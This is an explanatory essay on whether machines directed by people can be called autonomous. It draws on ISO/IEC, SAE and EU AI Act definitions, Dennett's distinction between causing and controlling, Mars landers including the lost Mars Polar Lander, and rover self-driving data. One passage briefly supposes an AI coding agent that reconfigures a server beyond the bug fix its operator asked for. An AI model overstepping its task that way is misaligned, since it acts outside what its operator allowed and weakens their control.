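# Whether machines directed by people can be called autonomous

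## What "autonomous" means and why its use for machines is disputed

In engineering, an autonomous machine is usually one that carries out a task without a person acting at that moment. Engineers apply the word to spacecraft that land on Mars, cars with nobody at the wheel, certain weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that complete tasks by taking a series of actions through software tools. The word is much older than these machines and comes from politics and moral philosophy, where it means self-government. That meaning makes the engineering use look odd, and critics ask what such a machine governs. When a lander touches down "all by itself", for example, engineers have planned the landing and written the software, and scientists have picked the site.

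The people behind a machine have two different roles. The designer builds, programs or trains it, which determines how it responds. The operator gives it its task and may supervise or stop it while it runs. One person can be both, as when a programmer writes a script and then runs it, but often they are different people. A machine that is independent of its operator may still depend entirely on its designer.

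### The senses of the word

The Greek word *autonomia* combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Greek writers of the fifth century BC used it for cities that lived under their own laws instead of those of a stronger neighbour. "Autonomous" still has this political sense, and it is applied even to places whose powers are considerably limited from outside. Few people would deny that Greenland is autonomous, although it runs its own schools and fisheries under an act that the Danish parliament passed in 2009, and Denmark controls its defence and most of its foreign policy.

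Immanuel Kant applied the word to persons rather than cities. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he calls a will autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous when it takes that law from something else, such as a desire for some result. In his example, someone who refrains from lying to protect their reputation acts heteronomously, while someone who holds to the rule even where a lie would bring no disgrace acts autonomously. Whether any machine could meet this demanding standard depends on where its goals come from.

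An engineer who calls a machine autonomous usually means that nobody has to act while it runs. This sense doesn't involve law, who chose the machine's goal, or whether it could have had another. The US military uses it when it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous systems*, a page by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, quotes and criticises a similar definition in the EU's new machinery rules. Under those rules, mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". bidt points out the odd result that a machine whose safety function fails stops being autonomous, when it would be more natural to say that it stops being safe. Roboticists also divide this independence into what a machine can do without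 help and what it is free to do without outside control, a distinction that matters a great deal for Mars rovers.

If the engineering sense of "autonomous" requires only that a machine run without a person operating it, even a household thermostat is autonomous. Once someone sets it to 20 degrees, it turns the boiler on when the temperature falls below that setting and off when the house has warmed enough, even while everyone is asleep. Most engineers would instead call it automatic, meaning that it carries out a fixed response without a person acting at that moment.

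It is harder to say what an autonomous machine has beyond this. The engineers' association IEEE, on a topic page about autonomous systems, says the difference lies in decision-making, because an autonomous system can compare the available actions with the criteria for its goal, rank competing objectives and act under uncertainty before any person has confirmed the choice. The thermostat has one objective and two possible actions, and the sensor reading determines which occurs. This seems a fair place to draw a line, although machines vary along a continuum. A thermostat with ten sensors and a rule for resolving conflicts between them still carries out a fixed, though longer, response.

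### Three official texts

Standards bodies and legislators have had to define the word or avoid it. The strictest definition is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations. It defines a system as autonomous only if the system can change its own goal, or the domain of use its makers intended for it, while nobody outside it intervenes, controls it or supervises it. It uses "automatic", or the variant "automated", for any system that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention", so a machine could run unattended for years without being autonomous.

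ISO/IEC also define heteronomy, as operation "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". On a plain reading, the definitions of autonomy and heteronomy don't cover every case, because the first concerns what a system could do to its own goal and the second concerns the conditions under which it works. A machine that no one can reach and that cannot change its goal seems to fit neither. ISO/IEC define an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a system that could replace its goal would fit poorly with the definition of AI in the same document. They define an AI agent as an "automated" entity that acts "to achieve its goals", without specifying who gave it those goals.

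When carmakers describe driving as "Level 2" or "Level 4", they are using terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). J3016 advises against using the word "autonomous" and lists it as deprecated, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic".

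The SAE committee gives two reasons against using the word "autonomous". First, robotics researchers long used it for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", but casual usage stretched it to cover everything a system does, until it meant the same as "automated". This obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside sources for important functions such as collecting data, which a buyer or regulator may need to know. SAE prefers to call a vehicle that does "cooperative". People also disagree about how much automation the word implies. Some reserve it for Level 5, some apply it at every level, and some state laws start at about Level 3. Second, in law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE argues that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands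 of users".

These reasons are not fully consistent. The first would allow the word for a car that did everything with its own sensors and computers, and SAE concedes that some driving systems "may indeed be autonomous" in that sense, but the second rules it out for every car. The second seems to matter more to engineers. In Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, a contributor, Nicols, explained that the term suggests a vehicle with its own decision-making process, "almost like a self-governance", and that engineers think this inappropriate.

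J3016 itself describes a case in which "obey" needs some qualification. A Level 4 system is driving a car in a fast convoy with small gaps between the vehicles, and the user asks to take over the driving. The system may delay the handover until it has taken the car out of the convoy, because a human driver may not be able to hold such gaps safely. During the delay, the car follows a designer's rule about when to comply with an operator instead of doing what the operator has asked. SAE's larger point still holds, since the car is following somebody's rule, but "the commands of users" leaves out the rules that designers set. The committee also leaves decisions about whether, when and where to travel outside the driving task it describes, because it regards them as the user's. Where a driverless taxi fleet automates even the choice of destination, it does so for purposes that a dispatcher has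 defined.

SAE wrote J3016 jointly with ISO, which published an equivalent version in August 2021 as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. That document avoids the word "autonomous", while another that ISO published eleven months later defines it. The two don't contradict each other, since different committees wrote them for different readers, but they show how far the experts are from a common usage.

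European legislators put the word "autonomy" into a legal definition. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, and it may adapt after deployment. A note to ISO/IEC's own definition of an AI system uses nearly the same phrase, but refers to "varying levels of automation". The amendments of July 2026 left the Act's wording on autonomy unchanged, according to CMS (2026), a law firm's guide to them.

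The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, explains that varying levels of autonomy means that systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to work without human intervention. This does not include changing their own goals. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, set the threshold very low, excluding only systems that work solely under full manual operation. A program that needs a person to supply each input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself and no human has "explicitly and exactly specified" that output.

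*EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, from Conventus Law, objects that autonomy should be a key concept but the guidelines seem to reduce it to whether someone controls the system manually. The objection is fair, because much ordinary software would count as autonomous by that test. Most of that software still falls outside the Act because the Act separately requires inference. Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which seems to describe the thermostat.

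Inference does not give a clear boundary either. The European Commission counts search methods and reasoning from hand-encoded knowledge among AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula its programmers wrote. Yet that program compares actions with a goal and picks one, which is close to IEEE's account of autonomous decision-making. The Commission also says that inference brings about a system's autonomy, so the two requirements are less separate than they appear in Article 3's list.

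The Act uses "operator" more broadly than usual, to cover providers, manufacturers, importers and others. The "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, roughly the designer. The "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority, roughly the operator in the ordinary sense.

### A thermostat, a lander and a coding agent

The table below applies some of the SAE and EU wording by analogy, because SAE wrote for road vehicles and EU law has little practical bearing on spacecraft. The thermostat is a simple one with a dial. The lander descends to Mars without anyone on Earth steering it, because radio signals take minutes to travel between the planets. The coding agent is told to fix a bug in a program, then reads files, edits them and runs tests until the tests pass.

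| Machine | ISO/IEC: can it change its own goal or domain of use? | SAE International: is it self-sufficient, and does it govern itself? | EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it: is it partly independent of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No; automatic | Self-sufficient, but it follows the dial; "automated" is the better word | Arguable; in any case not an AI system, because people wrote its fixed rule |
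| Mars lander | No; automatic | Self-sufficient during the descent; not self-governing | Yes; whether it is an AI system depends on its software |
| AI coding agent | Not by design; open to dispute if it can widen its own task | "Cooperative" if it relies on a remote model; not self-governing | Yes, and normally an AI system |

The texts disagree most clearly about the lander. It is independent of people in the EU's sense and, while it descends, in the sense roboticists originally had in mind. For ISO/IEC it is still automatic, because if its software steers it away from a boulder to smoother ground, it is pursuing the same goal of landing. It is also the machine that falls between ISO/IEC's two terms, since nobody can intervene during the descent.

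The thermostat's entry in the EU column is open to doubt. It produces its output without anyone operating it, which suggests some independence, but its designer and the householder have together specified exactly what it will do at every temperature. Different software could settle the matter. A heating controller that finds complex patterns in meter readings and weather forecasts resembles the energy systems that the Commission gives as examples of AI, while one that merely predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average falls outside the EU definition. None of these devices is autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition, because none can change its own purpose.

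Legislators have argued about the case of the coding agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not define "agent" and treats the omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by what they do, whatever their architecture. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission for clarity and warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. That definition already mentions autonomy, which suggests that Lagodinsky had more in mind than the absence of manual control. The Commission later updated its published answers. According to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), they confirm that agents can qualify as AI systems, since an agent typically combines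 a general-purpose model with an interface. The Commission applies the Act's ordinary duties to agents, including, from August 2026, transparency rules for those intended to interact with people or generate content.

Under SAE's test, the same agent is cooperative if the servers that run its model count as an outside entity. If the user moves the model onto a laptop and disconnects the network, the agent becomes self-sufficient, even though it may make exactly the same edits to the same files. ISO/IEC's question has no quick answer here. A coding agent that moves on from the fault to reconfigure the server has gone beyond the job its operator described. It may have modified its goal, or it may have pursued the original goal by means nobody expected. The answer depends on what the goal was, and the instruction may have been too short to make that clear.

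### The sceptical argument

SAE's legal objection reaches well beyond cars. In general form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomy is self-government.
2. People set a machine's goals, rules and limits.
3. What others set is not self-government.
4. So no directed machine is autonomous.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that people set everything in the machine that could count as governing. If they set limits and leave some matters open within them, it follows only that the machine does not govern itself in the matters they settled. The thermostat easily fits the strong reading, because its designer fixed the response, its operator fixed the temperature, and nothing else was left to settle. A coding agent fits it less easily, because the operator asked for a repair but no person chose which file the agent would open first.

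Someone who wants to keep the engineering usage can deny premise 1. "Autonomous" then has two meanings, much as "memory" does for people and for computers, and the sceptic has refuted a claim that engineers never made. Recital 12 fits this reply well, since it explains autonomy without mentioning self-government. The reply fits ISO/IEC's definition less well, because the power to change one's own goal is at least related to self-government. If the word does have two meanings, calling a machine autonomous no longer justifies the inferences people draw from self-government, such as that an autonomous agent answers for its own conduct. Nicols worried that people draw such inferences anyway, and recognising a second meaning will not stop them. SAE instead accepts the sceptic's conclusion and uses the term "driving automation".

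The political sense of "autonomous" suggests an objection to premise 3. Greenland governs itself using powers granted by a Danish statute. A surgeon operates on patients assigned by the hospital, under rules written by a professional body, and her colleagues would still say she has autonomy in the operating theatre. Even Kant does not require people to invent the moral law; a child can learn from her parents not to lie and later hold to the rule as her own. If these are cases of self-government, then self-government can originate in others. A sceptic can reply that Greenlanders voted for their act in a referendum and that the surgeon can resign, so in each case there was already someone who could accept or refuse the arrangement. A defender of machine autonomy would have to say what in a lander or a coding agent plays that part. A more modest objection is that premise 3 treats self-government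 as all or nothing, while the phrase "varying levels" implies degrees.

Premise 2 seems plainly true of a thermostat but less so of systems that learn. A thermostat's designer writes its rule, whereas the designers of a trained system choose the data and the measure of success, and training produces a rule that they may be unable to state. The European Commission allows for "implicit" objectives, which no one has stated but an observer may deduce from a system's behaviour. These may arise from the training data or from interaction with the environment, and someone who denies premise 2 can cite them as goals that no person set. The sceptic will reply that people chose the data and ran the training, so they set whatever resulted, even if they did not foresee it. But this reply uses "set" to mean "caused", and the sceptic would still need to show that whoever causes a machine's behaviour also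 controls it.

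## The difference between causing and controlling, shown by landing on Mars

The sceptic's last reply assumed that whoever causes a machine's behaviour also controls it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) denied this in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), a lecture on free will. He held that causation and control "are not the same thing" and cited ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. If he is right, people can supply everything that goes into a machine and still not control it while it runs. Landings on Mars are a good test, because engineers prepare the descent for years but can change nothing once it begins.

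### The bullet, the guided missile and the machine that corrects itself

A bullet follows a ballistic trajectory, which means that after the shot only gravity, the air and whatever it hits affect its course. The shooter causes the bullet to go where it goes by choosing the target, allowing for the wind and pulling the trigger. But if a gust then pushes the bullet thirty centimetres to the left, the shooter may see this through a telescopic sight but can no longer correct it.

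The operator of a guided missile still has a connection to it, and can see on a screen that it has drifted, send a correction and see whether the correction worked. This remote control depends on feedback, meaning information about what the missile is doing that arrives soon enough to use, and on a working link through which the operator can still change what the missile does. If an enemy jams either one, the missile flies on much as the bullet does, even though the operator is still holding the joystick.

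With local control, the machine does both the sensing and the correcting. In an interview with the physicist Carroll (2020), Dennett described how this could come about, using a thought experiment he was developing with the philosopher Keith Frankish. Someone flies a drone with joysticks while watching a small screen. Engineers then transfer every decision the pilot makes to the drone's own computer, so that the drone makes the corrections itself. They can discard the screen first, because it only displays data that the drone already has.

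Control requires more than responding to one's surroundings, since a gust affects the course of the bullet, the missile and the drone alike. Something must also react to the drift by reducing it. Nothing does this for the bullet, the operator does it for the missile, and the onboard computer does it for the drone. People built and launched all three and picked their targets.

The more ways a machine can vary, the more there is to control. Engineers call each independent way a degree of freedom, such as the movement of a joint in a robot's arm. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020), his university's news site, that a degree of freedom is "an opportunity for control". He thought people have millions of them, since they can direct their thoughts as well as their limbs.

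In *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, Dennett (2018) equates autonomy with self-control and finds a simple form of it in bacteria, oak trees and ants. In the interview with Carroll, he was happy to treat a thermostat as a little agent whose only desire is to keep to its setting. Since even this automatic device has local control, we cannot use Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling to separate autonomous machines from automatic ones, but we can use it to identify who or what is correcting a machine at a given moment.

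### Why nobody on Earth can steer a landing

NASA first landed on Mars on 20 July 1976, when Viking 1 was 348 million kilometres from its control room in Pasadena, California. A radio signal took about 19 minutes to cover that distance. *On Mars* (Ezell and Ezell, 1984), NASA's history of the project, describes how the flight team followed the descent that night. Their monitors showed a curve of the predicted altitude over time. As data arrived from the spacecraft, points appeared on the graph one by one, and the first fell exactly on the curve.

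The data on the team's screens was about 19 minutes old. The commentator, Albert Hibbs, told his audience that nobody at the centre had any control over the spacecraft. At 4:53 a.m. he remarked that Viking should be on the surface by now, "one way or another". The team would not see the parachute open for another sixteen minutes. The data then showed the lander slowing from 4,718 metres per second, at an altitude of nearly 99 kilometres, to 54 metres per second at 1,463 metres. Its engines started just below that altitude, and it touched down 2 minutes 17 seconds after the parachute opened.

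If a point had strayed from the curve when the parachute opened and a controller had replied at once, the reply would have reached Mars about 38 minutes after the event, when the lander had been on the ground for more than half an hour. Like the shooter looking through the sight, the team could see what was happening, though late, but could not affect it.

Later landings took place when Mars was nearer, but this made no practical difference. The one-way delay was nearly 14 minutes when the rover Curiosity landed in August 2012, and NASA gave it as 11 minutes 22 seconds for the rover Perseverance in February 2021. Each rover took about seven minutes to descend from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. By the time people on Earth learned that Perseverance had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the surface for more than four minutes. An instruction sent at that moment would have arrived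 nearly sixteen minutes after the landing. Even when Mars is at its closest, about three minutes away by radio, a controller would have time for at most one correction per descent.

Delay does not always rule out remote control, though. Viking 1 spent a month in orbit around Mars with its lander still attached. NASA had planned the landing for 4 July 1976, but pictures from orbit showed that the chosen site was rougher than expected, so the team postponed the landing and picked another site. The pictures and the new commands each took many minutes to arrive, but the terrain did not change in the meantime. Remote control works if a correction can arrive before the situation has changed too much. That is often possible for a parked rover, but impossible for a lander falling at hundreds of metres per second.

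The Viking orbiters, which stayed above Mars after releasing the landers, show that control can also move on board gradually. Their mission was due to end in 1978, but NASA extended it until 1980 because they were working so well. According to *The Autonomous Viking* (Hutchings, 1983), the ground crew spent two years making the orbiters autonomous step by step as delays in controlling them from Earth increased. The crew were the spacecraft's operators, but they took on part of the designer's role when they prepared the orbiters to do work they had been doing themselves.

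### What engineers fixed in advance and what Perseverance computed

Perseverance reached the atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometres an hour, inside a capsule with a heat shield. The capsule's weight was off-centre, so it flew at a slight angle and generated some lift. The onboard computer steered by firing small thrusters to roll the capsule, which changed the direction of the lift. It needed to steer because the density of the air on any given day differs from the forecast.

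Perseverance's parachute opened about four minutes after entry, some 11 kilometres up. Curiosity's computer had released its parachute at a set speed, but Perseverance's engineers wrote a rule based on the estimated distance to the target. The parachute would open a little earlier if the capsule was going to overshoot and a little later if it was falling short. NASA expected this change alone to roughly halve the area where the rover might land. Once the parachute was open, the capsule drifted with the wind, and neither the engineers nor the computer could steer it, much as no one can steer a bullet after firing it.

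After the heat shield dropped away, a camera began to photograph the ground. Until then the computer had estimated the rover's position by adding up its measured movements since before entry, and the estimate could be wrong by around three kilometres. Perseverance reduced this error with terrain-relative navigation, which finds a position by comparing the ground below with a map. Engineers had stored a map of the site on board, made from a NASA orbiter's pictures. The software first matched a few large patches of the map to the camera image to get a rough position. It then matched many smaller landmarks to get the position to within tens of metres, and the whole process took about ten seconds.

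A second stored map showed how engineers had graded the ground for steep slopes, rocks and other hazards. From the corrected position, the software worked out which places the rover could still reach and selected the safest. About two kilometres up, the rover and its descent stage, a frame with eight rocket engines, dropped free of the parachute and flew sideways towards the chosen spot while slowing down. Some 20 metres above the ground, the descent stage lowered the rover on cables. Once the wheels were on the ground, the engines had less weight to hold up, so their thrust dropped. When the thrust stayed low, the software registered a touchdown, cut the cables and flew the descent stage away to crash at a safe distance.

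| Stage | What people had fixed | What the onboard computer worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The target and the method of steering | How far the capsule had strayed, and which way to roll it |
| Parachute | The rule linking release to distance from the target | The moment of release |
| Map matching | The map and the matching method | The rover's position above the site |
| Landing place | The hazard grades and the standard of safety | Which places were within reach, and the safest of them |
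| Powered descent | The planned speeds and the height for lowering the rover | The thrust needed from moment to moment |

In the fourth row, Perseverance's computer worked out where the rover was during the descent; it did not inspect the ground for rocks. People had done that months earlier, using pictures from orbit, and if they had missed a boulder, the rover would have had no way to avoid it. The engineers knew which parts of the site were safe, but they couldn't know which part the rover would be drifting over at the time.

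That was still local control by Dennett's standard. When the wind carried the rover off course, the computer measured the error and the engines reduced it. Nobody on Earth could have made that correction.

Designers control a lander in the full sense before launch. They run its software, see what happens and change the code, so they have both feedback and a way to act on it. How much this helps depends on how closely the tests resemble Mars. Mars has thin air and weak gravity, so nobody can rehearse a complete descent on Earth. Engineers instead test the parts separately and simulate the whole descent.

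Kevin LaGrandeur, who studied technology and society at the New York Institute of Technology, drew attention to this limit in *Outside View* (2012), a comment for a news agency a few weeks after Curiosity had landed. He quoted the engineer Tom Rivellini, who had said that the lander's computer "has to do it all by itself, with no help". Although the mission had cost 2.5 billion dollars, LaGrandeur wrote, the people in charge were not exactly sure that this "artificial proxy" would work as they intended, because they could not test it completely. He saw in this an old unease about artificial servants, which he traced back through medieval stories of talking brass heads, and he asked whether people are too quick to rely on such machines.

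He was right about the testing, but it shows only that the engineers were uncertain. Uncertainty about how something will behave doesn't make it independent. Engineers can't fully test a bridge against the worst storm of the coming century, but that doesn't make the bridge autonomous. With a lander, though, no one can correct an error during the descent if the tests missed it.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

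This is probably what happened to Mars Polar Lander, which NASA sent towards the planet's south polar region in 1999. NASA lost contact shortly before the descent that December and never regained it. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, and an independent team under Thomas Young investigated the loss. They had little direct evidence. The JPL board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, lists the lack of telemetry (data radioed back from the spacecraft) during entry, descent and landing under project and programme decisions.

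According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the JPL board judged several failures plausible, including loss of control in flight, ground too rough for the lander's design, and engines that shut down too early. Young's group, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, also mentioned that the parachute might have covered the lander after touchdown. After extensive tests, early engine shutdown appeared to be the most probable cause.

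Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its three legs that were supposed to detect the ground so that the engines would stop on contact. When the legs sprang open high above the surface, the jolt could produce a false touchdown signal. The engineers had intended the software to ignore the sensors until the lander was about 40 metres up. But the false signal stayed in the computer's memory, and when the software began to check for a touchdown at 40 metres, that signal caused the engines to stop. Spaceflight Now reported Young's explanation and put the crash speed at about 50 miles an hour.

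Falling from that height takes little more than two seconds, if the impact speed is correct. Even an operator in orbit around Mars, with a clear view and almost no signal delay, would hardly have had time to restart the engines, so distance from Earth was not the only obstacle.

Internet Scout's *Report of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, a short notice of the findings, describes Young's team as "almost certain" about the shutdown and the JPL board as calling it the "most probable cause". The board's wording fits the evidence better, because tests on Earth can show that the legs produce false signals and that the software would have acted on one, but not that the lander survived long enough for this to matter. In testimony to Congress, reproduced in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young acknowledged that without data from the descent, nobody can know whether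 the lander even reached its final stage.

If the reconstruction is correct, the lander followed its program exactly, and it crashed because the program its engineers had written didn't do what they wanted. SAE's phrase about machines that "obey the commands of users" obscures this possibility, because "obey" can mean either doing what the engineers wrote or doing what they wanted.

It is hard to say who controlled the lander in its last two seconds. The engineers had caused the shutdown, but they did not know it was happening. Until then the lander had controlled its own descent, using radar to measure its height and speed and engines to correct them. The false signal made it shut off those engines, so it could no longer correct its fall. It was still free from outside control, but it no longer had local control in any useful sense, so nobody and nothing controlled the fall.

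The lander had information that could have exposed the error. Its radar had just measured a height of 40 metres, which started the check for a touchdown. A person looking at both the height reading and the touchdown signal would have seen that they could not both be right. Dennett asks what any agent, including a robot, can notice, and whether it can notice that it is noticing it. Mars Polar Lander registered both its height and a touchdown, but no part of its software compared them.

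The engineers' best chance to control the outcome came before launch. Investigators found the false signals by testing after the loss, which suggests that a similar test before launch could have revealed them. Young's team named inadequate funding and margins as the underlying cause, according to Internet Scout. Designers applied what they learned from the lander's probable failure to later spacecraft, including Curiosity and Perseverance, for which engineers relied on a sustained drop in thrust to detect touchdown.

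### Whether a plan written in advance is still control

An engineer might say the comparison with a bullet is unfair. The people who wrote Perseverance's software decided in advance what it should do in each situation they foresaw. If the capsule was overshooting, the parachute should open early, and if the ground below was dangerous, the rover should fly somewhere safer. A general who leaves standing orders is still in command of the troops who carry them out while he sleeps. On this view, the engineers also controlled the landing, but they did so beforehand.

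Engineering usage gives the objection some support. Textbooks describe "open-loop" control, which involves no feedback. A simple washing machine runs each stage for a set number of minutes, however dirty the clothes are, and engineers say that its timer controls the wash. Dennett is entitled to use "control" more narrowly, so that it requires feedback, but he can't then show that the Mars engineers lacked control in every sense.

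He would probably start by replying that the engineers had written a conditional plan, which assigns an action to each set of conditions, but did not know the actual conditions in time to control the landing itself. To control it, they needed to know the wind, air density and position while they could still choose a different action if the planned one looked like a mistake. This information reached them more than eleven minutes late. Only the lander had it in time. The washing machine's timer does not use information about conditions, so a timer would be useless for landing on Mars. No fixed schedule of engine firings, however carefully calculated, would bring a spacecraft through unpredicted winds to a small patch of smooth ground.

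This seems to me the right place to divide the credit. I concede to the objector that the engineers decided far more by writing *f* than the shooter does, including what would count as a good outcome in situations they never saw. But *f* for Mars Polar Lander contained an error, and nobody could override it when it mattered, whereas the general in the example can be woken to intervene.

The objector may also say that the lander had no alternative. Its software is deterministic, so the same pictures and maps would have led it to the same place every time, and what looks like the lander's selection is only the result of the engineers' decision. Dennett holds that autonomy doesn't depend on whether a system is deterministic. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point more exactly in a draft, *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), kept in SAILDART, an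 archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. *Elbow Room* (1984) is Dennett's book on free will, and McCarthy complained that it never became concrete enough for people who build robots.

McCarthy imagined a robot with a ceiling and a stepladder to paint. If the robot reasoned that it was deterministic and would do whatever it was fated to do, it would be useless. It has to work out that it can paint either one first, and then that starting with the ceiling will keep paint off its feet. By McCarthy's definition, a machine "can" achieve a result if some sequence of its output signals would achieve it, even when the machine will in fact produce a different sequence. A bullet has no outputs, so in this sense it can't do anything. Perseverance could have landed at any of the places within its reach, because for each of them some series of engine commands would have taken it there. Its software had to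 establish which places those were before it could select one.

In the interview with Carroll, Dennett himself drew a comparison with bringing up children. Parents shape their children for years and eventually have to "launch" them, after which "they're no longer guided missiles". Society accepts the risk, he said, because it trusts that parents have done their best to produce responsible people who can control themselves. This explains how someone can form nearly all of another person's habits and then no longer control that person.

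Comparing a lander to a grown child overstates the lander's independence, though. A grown child can decide that the parents' advice was bad and stop following it, while Perseverance had no way to reconsider what counted as a safe place to land. Dennett wanted his imaginary drone to have more independence than this. After moving its controls on board, he and Frankish would have people stop reprogramming it between missions and instead give it information, suggestions and reasons, in a language it had learned by dealing with them.

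## What Mars rovers can do and what they are allowed to do

A lander has to complete its descent alone because no instruction can reach it in time. A rover can stop in front of a boulder and wait overnight while people in California study its pictures and choose a route around it. How far it drives without help therefore depends both on how well it can drive and on how much its operators let it do.

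*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while doing it. People use "autonomous" for both. The French word *autonome* can describe someone who manages to live independently, which is the first sense, while an autonomous region is free from outside control, which is the second. Having one quality does not guarantee having the other. A learner driving alone has a lot of self-directedness but little self-sufficiency, and the reverse is true of a good taxi driver whose passenger dictates every turn.

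### Too much freedom and too little

Bradshaw and colleagues plot self-directedness against self-sufficiency in a diagram and label its four corners:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

In the "burden" corner, the machine can do little by itself and people have to direct its every move. Designers would like to give the machine more freedom as it becomes more capable. They over-trust it if they give it freedom faster than capability, and under-rely on it if a rule or a nervous supervisor stops it from doing a job it could do. Even a machine that is both capable and free can cause trouble, because the people around it may be unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

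Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. Failure would have been so expensive that NASA did not fully trust the rovers' own capabilities and used a large team of engineers to micromanage them. The record of Opportunity, which landed in 2004, fits this description. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, a paper led by JPL's Vandi Verma, reports that Opportunity's software evaluated the terrain for only 2.4 kilometres of driving in 14 years. That is about 5 percent of the just over 45 kilometres the rover covered.

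A low percentage doesn't prove under-reliance, though. Bradshaw and colleagues' definition requires that the machine be competent to act in the situation at hand, and they do not say which drives the early rovers could have managed alone. Those rovers could react to an unexpected obstacle, but not to several close together, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). Engineers who stopped such a rover at the edge of a boulder field were judging its abilities correctly. Mars Polar Lander, which had complete freedom and probably a software error, seems to be the opposite case, a machine with more freedom than it could handle, although its engineers could not have supervised it.

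### McCarthy's memo and the Viking orbiters

Engineers were thinking about this division of labour long before they had a rover. In *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars*, a 1964 Stanford memo, John McCarthy discussed General Electric's plan for a 5,000-pound Mars lander called Beagle. The company's study had not discussed making the lander mobile, but McCarthy wanted it to drive around. Nobody could steer it from Earth, because the response delay would vary from a little over six minutes to almost 25, so it would need programs to steer it past obstacles.

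His plan relied heavily on people reprogramming the machine from Earth when it met conditions they had not expected. For this he wanted a small, error-free core of software that would let a signal from Earth interrupt and change the rest. He thought that by 1970 programmers would not be able to put "our concepts of what is interesting" into the program, define life well enough for the machine to recognise any form of it, or make the machine adapt to any terrain without further instruction.

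McCarthy was too optimistic about speed. He thought Beagle might manage only "very slow progress" of 10 to 100 centimetres a second, but Perseverance averages less than 3 centimetres a second when it steers itself. His list was more accurate, because people still tell rovers which rocks are interesting, and engineers still have more work to do when the terrain is unfamiliar.

The ground crew gradually made the Viking orbiters autonomous, which they could only have done by sending new instructions to machines already in orbit around Mars. McCarthy had wanted to be able to do this. Fear of losing the machine was a reason to allow the early rovers less freedom, but the risk to the orbiters favored allowing more. With the growing delays that Hutchings describes, the greater danger was that the orbiters would need help and not get it.

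### What the 90 percent figure counts

NASA's current rovers seem to have completed this transfer almost entirely. Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Curiosity has driven about 6.2 percent of its distance autonomously and Perseverance, as of 28 October 2024, about 90 percent. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, and better software explains only part of it.

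Perseverance's driving software is called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav. It receives a goal, such as a point farther along the route. Pairs of cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and the software uses the differences to build a height map. It then ranks about 1,700 possible paths over the next six metres and runs a slower check for collisions on the best few. According to JPL, that check treats each of the six wheels separately. The software checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead and avoids areas that human operators have marked as off limits. After selecting a path, it steers the wheels along it, photographs the ground again and repeats the process.

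The 90 percent figure measures the distance over which Perseverance used ENav to evaluate the terrain, which was about 90 percent of 32.1 kilometres. It comes from the paper on ENav by Toupet, Ono and colleagues, as quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*. Verma's earlier paper uses the same measure for the rover's first Martian year, when AutoNav, the general name for the self-driving system, evaluated 88 percent of 17.7 kilometres. But evaluating the terrain is different from choosing the route across it, and a rover could do the first for a whole drive without doing the second.

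Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, an account of the mission by its own engineers, break the distance down by driving mode. These are the modes the rover had used by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Steers around hazards it detects and areas people have marked | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| GUARDED | Checks the ground along a path from Earth and stops if something is in the way | 257 m | 0.6% |
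| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its image processing finds | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

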